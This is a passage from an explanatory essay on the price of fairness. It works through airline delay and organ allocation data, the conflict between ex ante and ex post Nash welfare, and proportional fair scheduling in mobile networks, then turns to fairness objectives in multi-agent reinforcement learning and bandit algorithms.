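| Airline 4 | 2,250 | 1,492.5 | 1,215 | 1,087.5 | 967.5 |
| Total | 4,230 | 4,020 | 3,952.5 | 3,907.5 | 3,870 |
| Loss of total | 0% | 5.0% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
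| Loss to the worst-off airline | 100% | 17.1% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 0% |

Proportional fairness reduces the total by 6.6%, far less than the 25% reduction possible with four airlines, and gives Airline 1 almost as much as the egalitarian plan does. Using α = 2 instead of α = 1 changes the total by only 45 minutes. The utilitarian plan saves the most minutes overall but none for Airline 1. On July 27, 2006, it saved none for two of the four airlines.

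The prices are higher when the researchers count each passenger's delay instead of each flight's. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so a slot saved more passenger minutes when it went to them. These are the losses of total utility:

| | Proportional fairness | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Flight delay, May 2005 | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Flight delay, July 2006 | 5.2% | 5.6% |
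| Passenger delay, May 2005 | 22.7% | 30.9% |
| Passenger delay, July 2006 | 21.3% | 26.8% |

For four airlines whose maximums differ in this way, the formula of Cao and colleagues limits the loss under proportional fairness to about 34%. The real losses were roughly two thirds of that. Worst-case limits can therefore be a reasonable guide to real losses when some people use the resource more productively than others, even if they greatly overstate the loss when everyone is similar.

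These percentages also depend on the zero point. In May 2005, proportional fairness saved 277.5 fewer minutes of delay than the utilitarian plan. That difference is 6.6% of the possible saving, but only 0.65% of the delay that would have remained under the utilitarian plan. If airlines would block a plan that gave one of them nothing, the utilitarian total was not achievable. The existing rule may be a more useful comparison, and all four airlines would have been worse off under it than under proportional fairness.

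### Organs and random values

Organ allocation also involves a trade-off between total utility and fairness. In 2021, 43,617 new patients joined the US kidney waiting list, and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. Giving each kidney to the patient who would gain the most quality-adjusted life years would disadvantage groups that gain less from a transplant. Cao and colleagues cite a study of the US heart transplant system by Hasankhani and Khademi, which found a lower price of fairness for proportional fairness than for the egalitarian criterion. They also cite work by John Dickerson and colleagues that found a small price of fairness in the standard model of kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors.

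We should generally expect proportional fairness to lose less total utility than egalitarian allocation. The average of people's utilities is at least their geometric mean, and no allocation has a higher geometric mean than the Nash one. If the egalitarian allocation gives everyone the same utility, its average equals its geometric mean, so its total can't exceed the Nash total. This is true even if the utility set isn't convex. The egalitarian total can be larger only when the egalitarian allocation gives people unequal utilities, as it does in the five-link network where raising α increased the total.

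The worst cases arise only when people differ systematically in how well they use a resource. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, studied markets without such differences, where each person's value for each item is an independent random draw from the same distribution. They proved that the share of total utility lost by using the egalitarian criterion tends to zero as the market grows, provided that very high values are rare enough.

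The proof for equal numbers of people and items treats the problem as matching, with a person linked to an item whenever they value it above a chosen threshold. Everyone can have a utility above the threshold exactly when the links allow each person to take a different item. With N people, this is possible once each person has about ln N links, where ln is the natural logarithm. Everyone can therefore get an item they value in about the top (ln N)/N of the distribution. The utilitarian criterion gives each item to whoever values it most, and that value is in about the top 1/N. In a large market, the values at these two levels are nearly the same unless the distribution has a heavy tail.

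The market size needed to keep the loss small depends on how values are distributed. With 100 people and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone can get about 0.95, while the highest value for an item averages 0.99, so the loss is at most about 4%. With exponentially distributed values, where a few are much larger than the average, the same estimate only shows that the loss is at most a third with 1,000 people and 22% with a million.

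The theorem is about the egalitarian criterion, but the argument from averages extends it to Nash welfare. If some allocation gives everyone a utility of at least m, the Nash allocation has a geometric mean of at least m, and therefore an average of at least m. If m is close to the utilitarian average, the Nash total is close to the best total.

However, independent draws leave out the main source of conflict between fairness and total utility, which is that some people gain less than others from almost anything they are given. A patient who would gain little from one kidney will probably gain little from most others, and a person who travels alone fills only one seat on any flight. The result is a good reason to expect fairness to sacrifice little total utility when people's tastes are varied and unrelated, as with the contents of a house, but a much weaker reason to expect this in medicine.

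### When options are all or nothing

The limits for convex sets can fail badly when nothing can be split. Suppose Asha and Bram can either give the only lamp to one of them, which is worth 1 to that person and nothing to the other, or sell it and buy each of them a candle worth 0.01. Their maximum utilities are equal, so the limit for a convex set would be 6.7%. But Nash welfare is zero if either of them has the lamp, so maximizing it means choosing the candles, with a total utility of 0.02 instead of 1. The egalitarian criterion also selects the candles. If the candles were worth less, the loss could be as close to 100% as desired.

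Flipping a coin for the lamp removes the loss, because each of them has an expected utility of 0.5 and the total is still 1. A convex set always contains compromises of this kind.

Lotteries help less when people's maximum utilities differ. In the budgeting problem of Nicosia and colleagues, maximising the product left 97% of the budget unspent. The best lottery for Nash welfare spends the whole budget on the first person's projects with a probability of about 0.495, for an expected total utility of 0.51. This reduces the loss of total utility to 49%, just below the limit of 50% for two people with unequal maximums.

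Many small items allow compromises without lotteries, but fairness can still greatly reduce total utility. Glazner and Leshem cite a proof that requiring envy-freeness up to one good can, in the worst case, leave only a fraction of the maximum total utility, and that this fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people. The same rate applies to proportional fairness when people can split the resource and have equal maximum utilities.

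### Whether the total means anything

The price of fairness compares sums of utilities, so it has a clear meaning only when it makes sense to add them. Rescaling one person's utility doesn't change which allocation maximizes Nash welfare, but it can change the price of fairness. If Lena multiplies all her values by ten, the Nash division of the orchard and the pasture stays the same, but the utilitarian division now gives her everything. Total utility under the Nash division is then 57.5 out of a possible 100, so the price rises from 3.8% to 42.5%, even though the land and everyone's tastes are the same.

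Changing the units of utility can reduce the price of fairness to zero. A proportionally fair allocation maximizes total utility when each person's utility is divided by the utility they get under that allocation, so dividing Lena's original numbers by 5 and Omar's by 7.5 has this effect. Someone who thinks utilities have no common scale can therefore reply that the price of proportional fairness is zero or any of a range of values, depending on an arbitrary choice of units.

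Bertsimas and colleagues give two reasons for using the sum of utilities anyway. Managers already use it, for example when they minimise the total cost of delays or maximise the total number of life years gained. And if people can pay each other, the sum is the only sensible measure of efficiency, because the winners from the allocation with the largest total can compensate the losers and still be better off. Fairness would then not require giving up any of the total, so the price of fairness matters most where payments are impossible or unacceptable, as with organs.

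Both reasons are convincing for minutes and money, and fairly convincing for life years. For tastes, rescaling everyone's maximum utility to 1 makes the sum well defined, but it assumes that everyone's best outcome is worth the same. The price of fairness then measures how far the Nash choice falls short under relative utilitarianism, which a supporter of Nash welfare has no particular reason to accept.

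## Gambles and averages over time

When two people flip a coin for a lamp, they have equal chances before it lands, but afterwards one has the lamp and the other has nothing. Nash welfare can be used to evaluate the flip before or after it happens, and the two evaluations can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose Asha and Bram can either each have a utility of 4 for certain or flip a fair coin. Heads gives Asha 9 and Bram 1, and tails gives the reverse. Ex ante Nash welfare is the product of their expected utilities. The flip gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so it scores 25, against 16 for the sure thing. Ex post Nash welfare is the average of the products in each outcome. Both outcomes of the flip have a product of 9, so the flip scores 9 and the sure thing, still at 16, is better.

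The utilitarian sum is higher for the flip, 10 to 8, on both readings, because adding across people and averaging across outcomes give the same result in either order.

### Four premises that conflict

Each of these premises sounds reasonable:

1. A person's expected utility measures how good a gamble is for that person.
2. If one option gives everybody a higher expected utility than another, it is better.
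3. If one option leads to a better outcome than another however the coin lands, it is better.
4. Nash welfare ranks definite outcomes correctly, so (4, 4) is better than (9, 1) and (1, 9).

The first two premises imply that the flip is better than (4, 4), and the last two imply the reverse, so at least one premise must be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) shows that the same conflict arises for every prioritarian criterion, including every alpha-fair criterion with α above 0.

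Those who take the ex ante reading reject the third premise, those who take the ex post reading reject the second, and utilitarians reject the fourth. The first is hard to reject in Nash's bargaining theory, where the utility numbers come from people's preferences between gambles. It is easier to reject if utility measures something else, such as health.

The ex ante reading also breaks the independence axiom, one of the standard conditions for ranking gambles by expected utility. Under this axiom, replacing one possible outcome of a gamble with an equally good one doesn't change how good the gamble is. The outcomes (9, 1) and (1, 9) have equal Nash welfare, and a fair coin flip between them gives expected utilities of (5, 5), with a product of 25. But if (9, 1) replaces (1, 9) in the flip, (9, 1) becomes certain and the product falls to 9.

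### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that only a weighted sum of utilities avoids both problems. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three conditions. Each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility, the social ranking of gambles does too, and the social ranking agrees with people's preferences whenever they are unanimous. The social value of a gamble must then be

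a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility, the weights aᵢ are positive and b is a constant.

The proof starts with two gambles that give everyone the same expected utilities. Nobody prefers one to the other, so they must rank equally, and social value therefore depends only on the list of expected utilities. A half-and-half mixture of two gambles produces the list halfway between theirs. Because the social ranking follows expected utility, the mixture's social value must also be halfway between theirs. Mixtures in other proportions work the same way, so social value has a constant slope in every direction and is a weighted sum of the expected utilities plus a constant. The product fails this test because it is 9 at both (9, 1) and (1, 9) but 25 at (5, 5), halfway between them.

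The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double the numbers that represent one person's preferences, we must halve that person's weight to keep the ranking the same. A planner who can't compare utilities between people therefore has no way to choose the weights. Mongin and Pivato also discuss Amartya Sen's objection that numbers derived from choices between gambles may reflect people's attitudes to risk rather than their welfare.

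Maximising Nash welfare determines how much weight each person's utility gets, but these weights change with the available options, whereas the weights in Harsanyi's utilitarian sum are fixed. This is why Nash welfare violates the independence axiom.

### Diamond's objection and the second flip

The economist Peter Diamond replied in 1967 that Harsanyi's conditions leave out the value of a fair chance. If two people want a prize worth 1 to either of them, a utilitarian is indifferent between giving it to the first person and flipping a coin, because total utility is 1 both ways. Diamond preferred the flip because it gives the second person a "fair shake". Ex ante Nash welfare, the product of expected utilities, is also higher for the flip, at 1/4 compared with 0. Ex post Nash welfare, the product of the utilities people end up with, is 0 whoever gets the prize, so it can't rank the two options.

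Harsanyi answered that people's positions in life are already the result of a great lottery, so another flip adds nothing. He also argued that social choices should meet the same standards of rationality as personal ones. Mongin and Pivato agree with Sen that this second argument begs the question, because the dispute is about what those standards are.

In defence of Diamond, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed that, when people disagree about two equally good options, randomising between them is better than either. They also required that if two options are equally good, a mixture with chances of 3/4 and 1/4 is as good as the reverse mixture. Together with some standard conditions, these requirements lead to quadratic formulas, one of which is the product of two people's expected utilities. The product for three people violates the second requirement. For example, (2, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1)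 both have a product of 8, but a mixture with a 3/4 chance of the first has a product of about 10.7, while one with a 3/4 chance of the second has a product of about 10.2.

If fairness depends on each person's chances, it is hard to justify stopping after one coin flip. Once the coin gives Asha 9 and Bram 1, the product of their expected payoffs is 9, and another flip would raise it to 25 again. Bram could ask for a new flip after every loss. Epstein and Segal reply that decisions can depend on the past. A parent who draws lots to decide which child gets a present has already treated the children equally and has no reason to draw again.

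Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that the ex ante approach can leave everyone worse off even without repeated flips. In a version of his example, the coin lands before the planner chooses. After heads, the options are (4, 4) and (9, 1), and after tails they are (4, 4) and (1, 9). No uncertainty remains, so Nash welfare selects (4, 4) either way. But a plan to choose the unequal option whichever way the coin lands would give each person an expected utility of 5 instead of 4. Judging each choice separately therefore lowers everyone's expected utility, which the ex ante reading was supposed to prevent.

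The planner could avoid this by choosing a whole plan before the flip and following it. Gustafsson objects that the starting point is arbitrary, because an earlier one might favour a different plan. Starting from the beginning of time would avoid the arbitrary choice, but a person's expected welfare at that point is unclear, since they might never have been born.

### Judging the outcomes

Fleurbaey (2009) defends the third premise in *Assessing risky social situations*. He imagines a being who ranks outcomes as the planner does but knows how the coin will land. This being would recommend (4, 4) whether the coin was going to land heads or tails. The planner can therefore work out the recommendation without knowing how the coin will land, and should follow it.

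His example is a climate change that will benefit either high or low latitudes at the other's expense. Either way, the distribution of well-being will be much worse than without the change. But if everyone has an equal chance of benefiting, their expected utilities may be no lower, and the change would then be harmless by an ex ante criterion. This is a good argument against the ex ante reading, at least for large, one-off risks that nobody can make up for later.

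The ex post reading is ambiguous because the product, the sum of logs and the geometric mean all rank definite outcomes identically, but their averages can rank gambles differently. Suppose a coin flip gives two people 1 each on heads and 9 each on tails, and the alternative is 4 each for certain. Both prefer the flip because its expected utility is 5, and they end up equal either way. But the average sum of logs is 2.20 for the flip and 2.77 for the sure thing, so a planner using logs would choose the sure thing against both people's preference. Fleurbaey considers this kind of paternalism hard to justify when there is no inequality to prevent.

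The average product errs in the other direction. If a coin flip gives both people 1 or both people 7, and the sure thing gives each 4.5, both prefer the sure thing because the flip's expected utility is only 4. But the flip has the higher average product, 25 compared with 20.25.

Fleurbaey's solution is to convert each outcome into the equal level of utility that Atkinson used, which for Nash welfare is the geometric mean, and then average those levels. The reasoning has two steps:

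1. Under Nash welfare, (9, 1) and (1, 9) are each as good as (3, 3). Replacing an outcome with an equally good one shouldn't matter, so Asha and Bram's flip is as good as 3 each for certain.
2. If everyone has the same utility in every outcome, the group is like a single person taking a risk, so the planner should use expected utility.

The geometric mean gives the right choice in both examples where the group shares the same fate, and still ranks (4, 4) above the flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9). But it makes the ranking depend on people whom the choice can't affect. Suppose one person can have either 4 for certain or a coin flip between 1 and 8, with an expected utility of 4.5. If nobody else counts, the average geometric mean favours the flip. If we include a second person who has a utility of 1 whatever happens, the flip scores (√1 + √8)/2, or about 1.91, and the certain option scores √4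 = 2, so the choice reverses. Fleurbaey acknowledges this drawback, which could force a society to consider the utilities of the dead when deciding for the living.

The table compares the rules, using the results in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for the last three columns:

| Rule | Flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | Sure (4, 4) | Follows expected utility | Always respects unanimous preferences | Ignores unaffected people |
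|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 10 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product of expected utilities | 25 | 16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average sum of logs | 2.20 | 2.77 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average geometric mean | 3 | 4 | Yes | No | No |

Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin proposed combining the ex ante and ex post readings. With geometric means, the flip scores 5 ex ante and 3 ex post, so an equal mix gives 4, the same score as the sure thing. Fleurbaey objects that such a mixture combines the faults of both readings.

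### Agreeing on a plan

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of online essays, defends the ex ante reading and rejects the independence axiom. He uses "geometric rationality" for several methods that tend to maximise an average logarithm, including Nash bargaining and Kelly betting. In Kelly betting, named after John Kelly, not Frank Kelly, a gambler sizes each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Kelly betting satisfies the independence axiom, though, because it takes the logarithm of each outcome before averaging.

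In one of Garrabrant's examples, a married couple must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either. These utilities fit the story:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If Alice and Bob had to choose between Atlanta and Boston, they would choose Boston. But suppose they agree on a plan before they hear about the job. With Boston as the fallback, their expected utilities are 2 for Alice and 9 for Bob, and the product is 18. With Atlanta, they are 2.4 and 8.4, and the product is about 20.2. The plan therefore uses Atlanta, the fallback Alice prefers, because Bob is likely to get what he wants anyway.

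The usual argument against breaking the independence axiom is that someone could exploit the couple, because when the job falls through they should prefer Boston and pay a small fee to switch. Garrabrant answers that they don't want to switch, because they still care about how the plan treated them both across all possible futures.

This works well for a couple who made an agreement, since they have a natural starting point for their plan. Garrabrant also thinks a couple should follow the plan they would have made, even if they never discussed a fallback. That is less convincing, because Bob would give up Boston in return for a chance he never knowingly agreed to. Garrabrant accepts that if Alice and Bob could freely transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate each other.

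### The average of logs and the log of the average

Repeating a gamble removes much of the conflict between the two readings. If Asha and Bram flip the coin every season for many years, each will average close to 5, so neither will be much better off than the other.

For each person, it still matters whether utility is averaged before or after taking logarithms. Someone whose utility alternates between 9 and 1 each season has a long-run average of 5, whose logarithm is 1.61. The average of the seasonal logarithms is only 1.10, the same as for a steady 3. A steady 4 has a logarithm of 1.39, so it is worse than the alternating utility by the first measure and better by the second. The first measure does not depend on when the utility arrives, while the second treats each season almost as if it belonged to a different person.

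Which one is appropriate depends on whether good periods can make up for bad ones. If people can store grain, the long-run average is a reasonable measure. If a harvest of 1 means starvation, later harvests can't compensate for it.

### The proportional fair scheduler

Only the average speed matters when downloading a file, because a pause of a few milliseconds makes no difference if the file arrives soon afterwards. Mobile networks use this to share a transmitter between phones. In a simple version, the transmitter serves one phone in each time slot of a millisecond or two. The rate it could offer each phone changes from slot to slot as signals fade and recover.

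Judged slot by slot, Nash welfare is useless, because every phone but one receives nothing. The network instead tries to maximise the sum of the logs of the phones' average rates. Let Tₖ be phone k's average rate so far, and Rₖ the rate it could get in the current slot. If the average covers roughly the last W slots, then after each slot it becomes

(1 − 1/W)Tₖ + Rₖ/W if the network serves phone k

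(1 − 1/W)Tₖ if it doesn't

Every average therefore shrinks by a fraction 1/W, but the served phone's average also rises by Rₖ/W. With n phones and a large W, the sum of logs changes by approximately

(1/W) × (Rₖ/Tₖ − n)

Only Rₖ/Tₖ depends on which phone the network serves, so the network should serve the phone with the largest ratio of current rate to past average. That phone gets the largest percentage gain from the slot. *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms* attributes this rule to Qualcomm and connects it to Frank Kelly's fairness criterion. According to TU Berlin's *Scheduling Algorithms*, every 3G, 4G and 5G system uses the rule.

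The rule tends to give phones equal time. While a phone waits, its average falls and its ratio rises, until the rule picks it. If signals are steady, a phone's average is its rate multiplied by its share of the slots, so its ratio is 1 divided by that share. The rule keeps the ratios close together, so the shares end up equal.

When signals vary, the rule also serves phones when their signals are good. Suppose a phone near the transmitter can receive either 12 or 4 units of data per slot, and a distant one either 3 or 1. For each phone, the two rates are equally likely and independent of the other phone's. The table gives the long-run averages:

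| Rule | Near phone | Distant phone | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve the highest rate | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Take turns | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Proportional fair | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

A rule that always serves the highest rate never serves the distant phone, since that phone's best rate is below the near phone's worst. The proportional fair rule gives each phone half the slots, as taking turns would, but each phone's signal is good in three quarters of its slots instead of half. Both phones therefore receive 25% more data. With ten phones that vary in the same way, at least one almost always has a good signal, and the gain is close to 50%.

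Airtime is not always equal, because a phone that has a usable signal only a quarter of the time can't get half the slots. A long averaging window lets the network deliver more data by waiting for good signals, but it can leave gaps that are too long for a video call. A shorter window makes the service more regular but delivers somewhat less data.

### Fair objectives in learning systems

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that bring high rewards. When the system's actions affect several people, designers have to decide whether to take the logarithm of each person's reward before or after averaging over chance events.

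*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) maximises the sum of the logs of each person's expected total reward. The usual method for finding the best policy, the Bellman equation, does not work for this objective. It starts from the last step and works backwards, adding the immediate reward of each action to the value of what follows. This works when the aim is to maximise total reward, because the best action then depends only on the current situation. Under the log objective, the best action also depends on how well each person would have done if events had gone differently, just as Alice and Bob's fallback depended on California. Ju and colleagues instead choose how often the system should take each action in each situation. Each person's expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the sum of logs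 is concave, and standard software can maximise it.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two readings. They calculate each agent's expected reward from each starting situation, apply the alpha-fair function, and then average over starting situations. Suppose a coin flip determines the starting situation. One policy gives two agents expected rewards of (4, 4) from either start, and another gives them (9, 1) from one start and (1, 9) from the other. At α = 1, Xu and colleagues' objective favours the first policy. Ju and colleagues treat the random start as the first step of the process, so their objective averages over it before taking logs and favours the second. This difference determines whether the chance of a good start can compensate an agent for a bad one.

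Xu and colleagues also add a positive constant to every expected reward to avoid zeros. In this example, a constant above 3.5 would reverse their choice, so the choice depends on the zero point here too.

They proved that each update in the theoretical version of their training method never lowers the objective. They then tested practical versions in CleanUp and CommonHarvest, two simulated environments where agents do badly if they all pursue their own interests. Their agents achieved both fairer results and a higher total than agents trained to maximise the total, so the latter must have fallen short of the largest possible total. The result suggests that a fair objective can help agents learn to cooperate, although it can't raise the largest possible total.

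Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, study a system that repeatedly shows users two options and learns each user's preferences from their choices. It might choose the background music for a workplace. A user's score for an option is twice the probability that they prefer it to their favourite, so the favourite scores 1. The system can randomise, and its Nash welfare is the product of users' expected scores. This applies the ex ante reading to each round separately. Ahmed and Ghasemi contrast it with work that maximises the expected value of Nash welfare, and with work in which a different user arrives each round and fairness applies across rounds.

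They prove that fairness makes learning slower. When users share a single set of preferences, existing methods limit the growth of the total shortfall from the best policy to the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. With Nash welfare and conflicting preferences, the total shortfall in the worst case grows at least in proportion to T^(2/3), and their two algorithms match this rate apart from logarithmic factors. At that rate, eight times as many rounds give four times the total shortfall, which halves the average per round. Learning is slower because the system can learn a user's score for an option only by comparing it with that user's favourite, and playing that favourite may give everyone else a score of zero.
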